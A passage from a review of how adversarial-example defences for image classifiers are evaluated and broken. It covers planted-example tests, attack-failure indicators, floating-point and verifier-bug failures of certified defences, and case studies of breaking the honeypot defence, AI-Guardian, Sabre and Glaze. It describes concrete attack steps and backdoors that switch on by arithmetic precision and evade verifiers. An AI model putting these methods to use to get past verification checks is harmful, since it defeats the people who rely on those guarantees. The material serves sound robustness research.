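Tramèr did this calculation for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. None of the designers had claimed such a breakthrough, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Attackers later broke several of the detectors. The best RobustBench model now has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector paper that claims more than this at 16/255 is implicitly claiming a new record for classifiers at 8/255.

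The weak point of the argument is the search in the second step. When the detector is a neural network, nobody knows a practical way to search every image within ε/2, so the implied classifier is too slow to use. The detector's designers could still be right, because their claim implies only that a robust classifier exists, not that anyone can run it. Calling the claim implausible requires assuming that unlimited computing time wouldn't by itself produce much more robust classifiers.

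Tramèr had evidence for this assumption but no proof. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power. The implied classifier also uses no more training data than the detector, and needs extra computing time only when it classifies. Certified defences fit the pattern too. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. He gave this match less weight because anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every possible image.

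The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches. The usual measure of a patch is the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs.

### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether an attack failed only because it was too weak. They change the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the defence designers' own attack on it. If the attack fails on the changed model, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence of robustness.

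For an ordinary classifier, they keep every layer except the last and repeat these steps for each test image:

1. Make 999 randomly altered copies of the image inside the bound, and one more at its edge, with every colour value changed by the full amount allowed.
2. Run all the copies through the retained layers, and train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original and the 999 inner copies, and 1 for the copy at the edge.
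3. Check that the new layer gets all of them right. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Run the designers' attack from the original image and record whether it finds an image within the bound that gets the answer 1.

The edge copy is the planted adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's outputs to the same range as the original logits, because very large or small logits can be enough to make a weak attack fail, as happened with defensive distillation. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

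An attack can pass because the task is too easy, so they also try random changes. If these succeed about as often as the attack, passing is no evidence that the attack is strong. To make the task harder, they move the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted copy, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. They tried this on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that had 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy under three attacks. As the boundary moved closer, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded on every image.

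Detectors need two versions of the test, and a suitable attack has to pass both. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version, because a detector built for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new task. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an adversarial example that the detector flags.

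Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Attackers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences, so the test only confirmed what was known about them. The other two are better evidence for the test, because nobody had yet shown that those defences were weak.

One of them, by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had left the statistics of some normalisation layers unfrozen, so the model behaved differently during the attack than in normal use. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Yang and colleagues (2020) designed the other defence, a detector, but had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63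 on the inverted one. An attack that also imitated the internal features of a natural image scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to an error in one line of a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof no longer supports it. They think reviewers should be able to reject a robustness claim because of a failed test, without producing a full break.

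### Finding the fault in the attack

The planted-example test can show that an attack is too weak but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) use the attack's record of losses, gradients and intermediate images to look for the fault. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair. Some automate checks that researchers had made by hand since 2018.

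| Indicator | What sets it off | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | Use a smooth substitute (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many points or random choices (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
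| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack a stand-in and a loss that include the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The first two checks test for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before the attack is run, since either fault would make a full run pointless. The next three checks need a completed run. The last is a separate attack on ten images, for cases where the other checks find no problem but the original attack still fails.

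Silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but discards it, went unnoticed in many evaluations. Pintor and colleagues found the fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, so designers could run a standard attack as instructed and still overestimate robustness. When the researchers repeated the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack discarded a working adversarial example on 23% of the images.

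They applied the indicators to seven defences and repaired each attack accordingly. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images.

| Defence | Alarms in the original evaluation | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
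| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (with an added layer that misleads gradients) | Transfer failure, after a direct attack found no usable gradients | 74% | 1% |
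| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because attackers had already broken them, so the right repairs were largely known. The exception was Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had previously shown to be weak. They also checked two sound evaluations, one of an undefended model with 0% accuracy under attack and one of an adversarially trained model with 48%, and neither was flagged.

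On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still gave alarms after the repairs, which suggested that a better attack existed. The hand-built attack of 2020 was one.

The indicators also revealed problems with parts of AutoAttack. Its DLR attack left Turning a Weakness into a Strength with 68% accuracy, while its cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 3%. Deep Neural Rejection kept 20% accuracy under the DLR attack and 2% under the cross-entropy attack. This model gives every class nearly the same score on inputs far from its training data, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes tiny and the loss stops giving useful directions.

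### What each method needs and what it gets wrong

A reader can do Tramèr's calculation in minutes from the defence's paper alone, provided it gives error rates at a stated distance. Some papers give only a summary score, which isn't enough to calculate a useful minimum. The planted-example test requires the defence's code, its trained weights and the code for the designers' attack. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 hours of GPU time to test 13 defences. They also had to adapt the test for models that don't end in an ordinary linear layer, and think this may be impossible for some, such as those that classify with generative models. The indicators require access to the model and a record of every step of the attack, which published papers hardly ever include. Designers are therefore in the best position to use the last two methods, since an outside attacker must first obtain or rebuild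 the defence.

Tramèr's calculation misses modest false claims. *The Odds Are Odd*, one of the thirteen defences of 2020, claimed the equivalent of 66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier had 79% at 4/255, so the claim looked plausible, although an adaptive attack had already broken the detector. The planted-example test, which takes more work, flagged the defence's original evaluation, so it is worth running even when a defence passes Tramèr's calculation.

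The planted-example test missed two flawed evaluations. The EMPIR paper used a working attack but aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because the model it builds labels every original image correctly. For a defence by Zhang and Wang (2019), random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

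Pintor and colleagues warn that their indicators detect only known faults. An attack that makes steady progress towards the wrong goal might trigger none of them. This could plausibly have happened with the designers' own attack on asymmetrical adversarial training, which tried to fool every detector at once when fooling one was enough.

False alarms are harder to count. Tramèr's calculation would give a false alarm if a detector really contained a breakthrough, and nobody has shown that any of the 12 did. The planted-example test can be so hard that even a good attack fails it. Since all 13 defences turned out to be weak, the study doesn't show how often the test would flag a sound evaluation. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences also failed the test. Those breaks still stand, because an adversarial example is valid however it was found, but the failures suggest that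 even better attacks exist.

The clearest candidates for false alarms come from the indicator that removes the limit on the change. It flagged six more models, five of them from RobustBench, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. They were right about the sixth, a detector by Stutz and colleagues, whose accuracy other attacks have since lowered to well below its AutoAttack score. Their conclusion about the five RobustBench models is more doubtful. One is by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose work Zimmermann and colleagues list among the variants of adversarial training that have held up over time. The automatic attack search of 2021 also barely changed the scores of such models. The indicator can give a false alarm because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search the small region inside the bound well.

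The number of affected images doesn't separate good alarms from bad ones. The indicator fired on two to five of the ten images for each of the five leaderboard models, and on three of ten for ensemble diversity, whose true accuracy was 0%. An attacker choosing targets has good reason to look closer when the indicator fires on an unusual defence, but probably not when it fires on a plain adversarially trained model.

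### How certified claims can fail

Certified defences rest on a proof instead of failed attacks, so a reader has to check that the proof is correct, that the code does what the proof assumes, and that the bound covers the input changes that matter. Researchers have documented several failures, and these came from code and computer arithmetic rather than from mistakes in theorems.

#### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers usually round the result of each step. The earlier cat-or-dog classifier has the score s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.2, which is 0.2 for the original image. The largest L2 change that can't alter the label is the distance to the decision boundary:

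R = |s| / ‖w‖ = 0.2 / √(4² + 6²) ≈ 0.0277

This is about 7/255. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, an adversarial example can lie inside it.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for attacks that succeed within the certified radius because of rounding errors. They moved each image towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring values that the computer can represent. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on an MNIST neural network. If the certificates were valid, both rates would be 0%. Ordinary software computed the distances behind these figures, and its rounding can make those distances slightly wrong too. When they required a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

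Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier designed either to prove that a network is robust on an image or to produce a counterexample. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to each value. Rounding errors then sometimes changed the label. They tested 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five standard ways of running the same network and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the fastest of the five, which also rounds least accurately.

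Both attacks work at the limit of what a verifier will certify. They refute the guarantee for particular images, but they don't suggest that a published certified accuracy is off by many percentage points. An attacker who wants to push accuracy well below the claimed figure would probably gain little from them.

Jia and Rinard point out that certifying a bound of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 isn't guaranteed to fix the problem, because the margin may be too small. Jin and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius. They recommend interval arithmetic instead, in which the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower limit of the radius.

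#### The network that actually runs

Interval arithmetic protects the result for an ideal network that computes exactly, but the network people run rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that someone who tampers with the network can make the two behave very differently. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. A single neuron that computes this sum can therefore detect which arithmetic the computer is using and switch on a hidden behaviour.

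They built such a backdoor into an MNIST network. The network had 98.11% accuracy in one kind of arithmetic and 0.11% in the other. Other backdoors depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images it processes together. One was active when the software PyTorch processed images one at a time on a graphics card, but not when it processed ten at once.

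Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All of them found the easiest order-dependent backdoor but missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-dependent one. The hardest backdoor never became active in the environments they tried, although it could in others. An honest designer is unlikely to build a network like this by accident, so the result matters more to someone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier would have to account for exactly how the computer running the network rounds and orders its calculations, and they don't offer one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem for certificates that limit how fast a network's scores can change.

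#### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. These are hard to notice because when one verifier certifies an image and nobody can find a counterexample, there is nothing to check the answer against. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by planting counterexamples, much as Zimmermann and colleagues had done to test attacks. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel chosen points near the edge of the bound, and used adversarial training to make the networks robust elsewhere. A verifier that certifies an image with a planted counterexample has a bug.

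Three well-known verifiers did so. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that handled average pooling wrongly. A pooling layer slides a window across the image, and the library treated every window as moving by its own width. On one network where the window moved differently, both verifiers, in one of their two modes, certified all nine images that had hidden counterexamples. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, had certified every case in a set of vision transformers at that year's verification competition, but that result later proved unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every case has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

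An attacker can easily look for such bugs by running an ordinary attack inside the certified bound. A single success refutes the certificate, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the certificate is correct. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples for 260 images, then attacked the images with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 random starts. For 206 of the images, neither attack found a counterexample.

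## 2020–2025: how experienced attackers choose their targets

Carlini told Cognitive Revolution in early 2025 that he decides which defences to attack mostly by reading the paper and comparing it with defences he has already broken. He skips the many papers that add something to adversarial training, such as training images from a generator or an extra term in the loss. He believes most of these claims are about right. He might lower the accuracy by another couple of percentage points, but he doesn't think that is worth much of his time. The defences he attacks look "a little more weird" because they rely on a kind of idea he hasn't met before.

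There is good evidence for skipping the variants. The automatic attack search of 2021 barely changed their scores. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) also left most of them out of *AutoAdvExBench*, a collection of defences for testing AI systems as attackers. They point out that dozens of variants differ in ways that matter for training a model but not for attacking it. An attack on one would very probably work on the others.

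Once he has picked a defence, Carlini looks for the earlier failure it most resembles. If the gradients are zero, for example, he finds the step that causes this, such as rounding, and works around it. He sees nearly every attack as a choice of which number to raise or lower and how to do it, and he starts with the simplest number that could work. Against image classifiers, his first or second idea usually succeeds. He needs more in areas he knows less well, and if five to ten ideas fail, he usually runs out and stops.

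Stopping there saves time, but an attacker who has tried only ten ideas drawn from past failures can't tell a sound defence from one that fails in an entirely new way. Other attackers could probably learn the most from a defence that fails in a new way.

### Why the break rate looks so high

Carlini said that choosing targets this way "artificially inflates" his success rate. Suppose researchers publish 100 defences. Sixty are familiar variants of adversarial training, and all of them are sound. The other 40 are unfamiliar, and 38 of them fail. Someone who attacks only the unfamiliar defences breaks 95% of them, while the break rate for all 100 is 38%.

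Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to quote the 95% as if it described the whole field. A reader should expect an unfamiliar defence to fail about 95% of the time, but one from a randomly chosen paper among the 100 to fail 38% of the time.

Publication habits can make the bias worse. If the attacker publishes only successful attacks, the two sound unfamiliar defences go unreported, and the record shows 38 breaks in 38 attempts. The attacker also learns nothing about the sixty familiar defences, so if five of them were unsound, nobody would find out that the true overall rate was 43%.

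Nobody knows what share of all published defences would fail under a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. They also searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defence, although their loose filter included some that didn't. The known breaks are therefore roughly 2% of the candidates, and attackers chose many of those targets because they expected to succeed.

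Carlini also told Cognitive Revolution that someone who always predicted failure would be almost as accurate as he is. In the invented example, that person would be correct for 95% of the unfamiliar defences but only 38% of the whole set. Most of the skill in predicting a break is therefore recognising which papers are variants of something sound. Carlini thought he might be better than some people at working out why a defence fails, which an attacker needs to know to build the attack.

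### What a break is worth

An attacker deciding whether to spend time on a defence has to weigh the chance of success against the cost and ask what anyone would learn from the result. A near-certain break does badly on the last point. If an attacker believes that a defence will fail with probability p, the verdict provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A defence with an even chance of failing gives one bit. At 95% the figure falls to 0.29, and at 99% to 0.08. Low cost can make up for this. By this crude measure, a 95% certain break that takes two and a half hours yields over four times as much per hour as an even bet that takes forty.

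The formula considers only whether a defence holds or breaks, but attackers can also learn from how it breaks. A familiar kind of failure teaches them little in this respect too. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) wrote that a break that amounts to applying gradient descent offers few lessons beyond the fact that one idea doesn't work. He thought a defence that took a sophisticated attack to break could be extremely valuable, because the attack would reveal something about adversarial examples in general.

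Researchers seldom treat breaking a single defence as a contribution. According to Carlini and colleagues, published attack papers usually identify new kinds of failure and break eight to thirteen defences at once. Someone who spends an afternoon refuting one paper may have nothing to publish, so many false claims probably go unchallenged because refuting them brings no reward.

The time it takes to attack a defence depends heavily on the state of its code. Carlini has estimated that breaking a published defence usually takes a few hours, but that assumes the code runs. For *AutoAdvExBench*, he and his colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code and could reproduce only 46. Most of the others still didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

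When Carlini published breaks of single defences, he usually had a further purpose, such as teaching, testing a new tool or criticising a conference's reviewing.

### The honeypot defence

In September 2020 Carlini recorded his screen while he broke a defence that CCS, a leading computer security conference, was about to publish. He posted the recording as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) because he thought people greatly overestimated how hard it is to break defences.

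The defence came from Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. During training, they plant a deliberate weakness in the network, so that adding a certain pattern to any image produces a wrong label. They expect an attack algorithm to find this planted shortcut before it finds a natural one. The attacked image should then produce values inside the network that resemble those of the planted pattern. If h(x) is the list of inner values for image x and φ is the average list for images with the pattern, the detector computes

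sim(h(x), φ) = h(x)·φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖)

and rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

The designers measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random natural one. Guessing would give 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, which had a bound 6.3 times larger.

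Carlini spent the first 26 minutes setting up his tools. By minute 44 he had reproduced the designers' own results, which he does to check that he is running the defence correctly. By minute 72 his first attack had brought the AUC down to 0.40, already worse than guessing. The attack maximised the classifier's loss minus a multiple of the similarity. The designers had tried the same formula, and Carlini couldn't explain why it had failed for them.

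A weighted sum can put its effort in the wrong place, as the 2017 attacks on detectors had shown. Carlini therefore alternated. While the image still had its correct label, he took steps to change the label, and once the label was wrong, he took steps to reduce the similarity. The two kinds of step often undid each other's work, so he removed from each label step the part that would affect the similarity. The standard way to do this with gradients gₓ for the label and g_d for the similarity is

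gₓ − g_d (gₓ·g_d) / ‖g_d‖²

With gₓ = (3, 4) and g_d = (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4), which still helps to change the label and, if the step is small enough, barely changes the similarity. By minute 142 the AUC was 0.017, meaning that the detector now rated almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than a natural one.

The designers had also claimed robustness to an attacker who doesn't know φ. Such an attacker can estimate φ by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging the network's activations on them, because the defence works by making those activations resemble φ.

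Shan and colleagues accepted the result. In their final paper, they say that the attacks weaken the defence, and they offer preliminary evidence for ways to limit the damage, which Carlini describes as added randomness and layers. He called his work a partial break because he didn't attack the amended version. The following year, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked a version of the defence that ignores a random sample of the inner values. The honeypot designers confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded detection. Four of the five attackers were undergraduates with no previous experience of such attacks, and Carlini advised them without writing any of the code, so beginners can evidently learn to do this quickly, at least with an expert to guide them.

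### AI-Guardian

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) gave two reasons for picking AI-Guardian out of the hundreds of defences published each year. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had accepted it, and it was "obviously insecure". Florian Tramèr had pointed it out to him. Carlini also wanted to know whether the language model GPT-4 could write all the attack code from his instructions. It could, although he was sure he would have been faster alone.

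The insecurity was obvious because the designers' results broke several rules in the 2019 guidelines. They reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time with an L∞ bound of 2.0. On the 0–1 scale, that bound lets an attacker replace any image with any other. They also reported less than 15% success for an attacker who could replace the central 90% of the image. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a bound of 0.75 but under 10% of the time at 1.0, even though a larger bound can't make the best attack weaker.

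AI-Guardian relies on a secret pattern and a secret shuffle of the class labels. Its network f labels ordinary images correctly, but when the pattern covers certain pixels, f gives each class another class's label, according to the shuffle. To classify an image, the defended model lays the pattern over it, runs f and reverses the shuffle. The attacker may examine f and see the defended model's scores for any image, but doesn't know the pattern, its position or the shuffle. The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to steal these secrets.

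Carlini recovered it by asking questions of the model:

- **Position of the pattern.** He submitted a blank image, then changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
- **The shuffle.** Training had made it unusually easy to push each class towards its shuffled partner. He ran ten steps of PGD for every pair of classes and took the easiest target for each, which needed no queries to the defended model.
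- **The pattern itself.** He used gradient descent to find the pattern that best reproduced the scores he had already collected.

He tested each stage on 100 models of his own, and every stage recovered its part of the secret each time. He had first tried to recover the pattern before the shuffle, which didn't work. On the designers' models, with a bound of 0.25, he got the label he wanted on 92% of images. If an attack counts only when it produces the chosen label, robustness fell from the claimed 98% to 8%. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. The designers, who had released their code, acknowledged that the attack fooled their defence.

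This choice doesn't quite fit the rule that Carlini described in 2025. AI-Guardian was unfamiliar, but he expected to learn little from finding out whether it was robust. The attack was worth his time because it let him test GPT-4 and show what kind of defence a leading conference had accepted.

### Sabre

A year later the same conference accepted Sabre, which cleans an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) again found results that couldn't be right. Accuracy was about 93% at a bound of 0.5, even though an attacker can turn every picture grey at that bound. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty steps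 of PGD.

The paper also compared Sabre with two earlier defences in misleading ways. It reported that attacks on adversarial training on MNIST succeeded 70% of the time, when the correct figure was about 11%. And it compared Sabre with ME-Net, which works similarly, without mentioning that attackers had broken ME-Net in 2020. The designers knew about that attack but hadn't tried the same kind on Sabre.

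Carlini later told Cognitive Revolution that one defence from this conference, evidently Sabre, took him an hour or two to break. He called that abnormally easy, then corrected himself to "maybe not that abnormally". The designers kept revising the code, and he ended up breaking four versions, changing about one line each time.

| Version | Why PGD failed | What Carlini changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
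| Original | An unnecessary use of BPDA replaced good gradients with poor ones | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A new rounding step had gradients pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third (May 2024) | Rounding to eight levels made the gradients zero | Skipped the rounding while attacking | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
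| Fourth (June 2024) | Each PGD step made the model more accurate | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The rounding step in the second version shows how a function can have a gradient everywhere and still send an attack in the wrong direction. The designers wanted rounding to have a usable slope, but their code in effect returned the rounded value minus a tiny multiple of the input. The slope was therefore slightly negative almost everywhere, so an attack that should have brightened a pixel darkened it instead.

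The attack's success rate on MNIST was low because the second version of Sabre turned every pixel black or white, which removes most small changes to the digits. Attackers had succeeded 13% of the time against this step alone in 2017, so the rest of Sabre had made the defence weaker. When Carlini rounded pixels to one decimal place instead, his attack succeeded every time.

The designers defended their paper in a reply that Carlini printed in full. They wrote that Sabre removes noise, and that natural recordings contain noise too, so a stronger filter could explain why accuracy rose under attack. They agreed that no model can do well at a bound of 0.5, but said that a given attack isn't guaranteed to find the harmful change. That is true, and it is also why their figure was such weak evidence of robustness. They had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks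 for each image, and they considered attacks designed against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. They also excluded attacks that don't use gradients, and Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

The designers acknowledged the first break but not the later ones. They said they had accidentally left the rounding out of the original code and that the defence needed it. After the third break they removed the rounding and said the new code matched the experiments in the paper. Carlini pointed out that the two statements couldn't both be true. He also found that PGD raised the fourth version's accuracy to 100%, where the paper had reported 93%. He sent the designers his adversarial examples for that version, but they didn't check them despite several requests.

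Repeated revisions like these add work that an attacker can't foresee from the paper. They also make it hard to say what the attacker has refuted. Here, the first break refuted the published claim, and the other three showed that particular repairs didn't work.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble everything everywhere* and thanked Carlini for discussions. Their defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of the network's intermediate layers. Fort explained in a blog post, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, that when an attack makes the network call a dog a car, the intermediate layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. An attacker should therefore have to fool all the layers at once.

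This claim was more serious than Sabre's. Attacks on the model produced changes that looked to people like the target class. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues including Carlini and Tramèr (2024), described this as perhaps more convincing than the defence's success against standard attacks. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues had already broken several defences that combined models or made random choices. In November the attackers reported that the new defence also masked its gradients, and that they had cut its accuracy to near zero.

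Their code contained a mistake. They ran PGD in up to twenty rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but they measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image. A pixel with the value 80 could therefore reach 88 in the first round, 96 in the second and 240 in the twentieth. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after the first four rounds. He told the attackers in December 2024. Jie Zhang agreed the same day, and two days later Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

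With the bound enforced, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* now reports a fall from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, so the defence is still broken, though less completely. The attackers could have caught the error by subtracting each original image from its final version and checking the largest difference. Experts had made a similar mistake with stochastic activation pruning in 2018, and in both cases the defence's designers helped to uncover the error.

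Fort disputes how weak the defence is. The attackers tested a model based on a quick public demonstration. Fort ran his own attacks on a stronger model that combines 54 layers and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. It doesn't contradict the attackers' 14%, which is for a different model, and it is still far below 48%.

He also disputes what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture he showed two attacked images. The model had labelled one "road" instead of "house" and the other "mountain" instead of "sea". Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some of these "adversarial examples" are pictures of something else. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens. If it is common, it would affect many published figures at this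 bound, including those for Fort's defence.

### Signs in a paper

The cases suggest several signs that an attacker can look for before running any code. The support for them varies a good deal.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Results that can't be true | AI-Guardian, Sabre | Arithmetic, which proves that the evaluation is faulty |
| No attack designed for this defence | Sabre | Many re-evaluations since 2017 |
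| A secret that queries might reveal | AI-Guardian | The 2019 guidelines and a few cases |
| Many added components | Sabre's revisions, the generative classifier of 2020 | Tests of single defences with and without the additions |
| An explanation like that of a failed defence | Sabre and ME-Net | Mostly Carlini's judgement, with some matching cases |
| An intuition that holds only in three dimensions | Carlini's general description | His judgement, though the geometry is sound |

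The geometry behind the last sign also explains why random guessing is a poor attack on images. In three dimensions, walking towards a flat boundary in a random direction typically takes only about twice the shortest distance. A designer who pictures three dimensions may therefore conclude from random tests that an image's nearest boundary is far away. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that he looks more closely at a defence when its designers justify it with this kind of intuition. He has published no count of how often such defences fail.

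He also distrusts familiar explanations of why a defence works. When he read the paper on one defence meant to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes, he immediately expected it to fail, because its designers' argument resembled those made for broken image defences. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly how he recognises such similarities, and compared this ability to a mathematician's sense of what ought to be true before there is a proof. An attacker can rely on hunches like this because a wrong one only leads to a failed attack.

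Readers need more than a hunch to dismiss a defence. Measuring how reliable these signs are would require recording them for a whole cohort of papers, attacking every defence in it, and counting the sound defences that showed them. Attackers who choose their own targets rarely see such defences.

### Who gets attacked, and why

Because so few people do this work, their tastes affect which claims anyone tests. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini wrote that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles. He was answering Ben Zhao, a designer of the honeypot defence, who by Carlini's account had written in a large online chat that Carlini didn't care about improving security. Carlini, who has broken several defences from Zhao's group, replied that nobody can fix a weakness they don't know about, and that he looks for work that is both interesting to him and important.

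He says enjoyment makes him more productive, and it probably does. But it is a poor guide to which failures would do the most harm, since a defence that is dull to attack may protect far more people than a puzzling one.

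## 2023–2025: choosing defences by who depends on them

A weak defence that nobody uses mainly misleads other researchers. A weak defence that people rely on may also lead them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. An attacker who is 95% sure that such a defence will fail learns little by breaking it, but the result can inform the people who installed it, who may be just as sure that it works.

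In 2018 it hardly mattered who depended on a defence because, as Carlini recalls, almost nobody was using machine-learning models. He and his co-authors checked their results with a defence's designers and then published. By 2023 hundreds of thousands of artists had downloaded one defence, and in 2024 policymakers were considering whether to rely on others.

### Glaze

A forger can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator such as Stable Diffusion (training it a little further) on a few of the artist's pictures. Glaze, a program from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it. The generator compresses each picture into a numerical code, and Glaze chooses its changes so that the code describes a picture in a different style. The generator should then learn the wrong style. The protected pictures are adversarial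 examples, but here the artist makes them and the forger tries to get around them. According to *Glaze* (2023), artists had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times by June 2023.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The team included Carlini and Tramèr. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, then had it draw ten subjects in each artist's style. Five people compared each result with one from a generator fine-tuned on unprotected pictures by the same artist. The success rate for an artist is the share of these 50 judgements that favoured the forgery made from protected pictures:

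s = (1/50) Σ over subjects Σ over judges of 1[protected version preferred]

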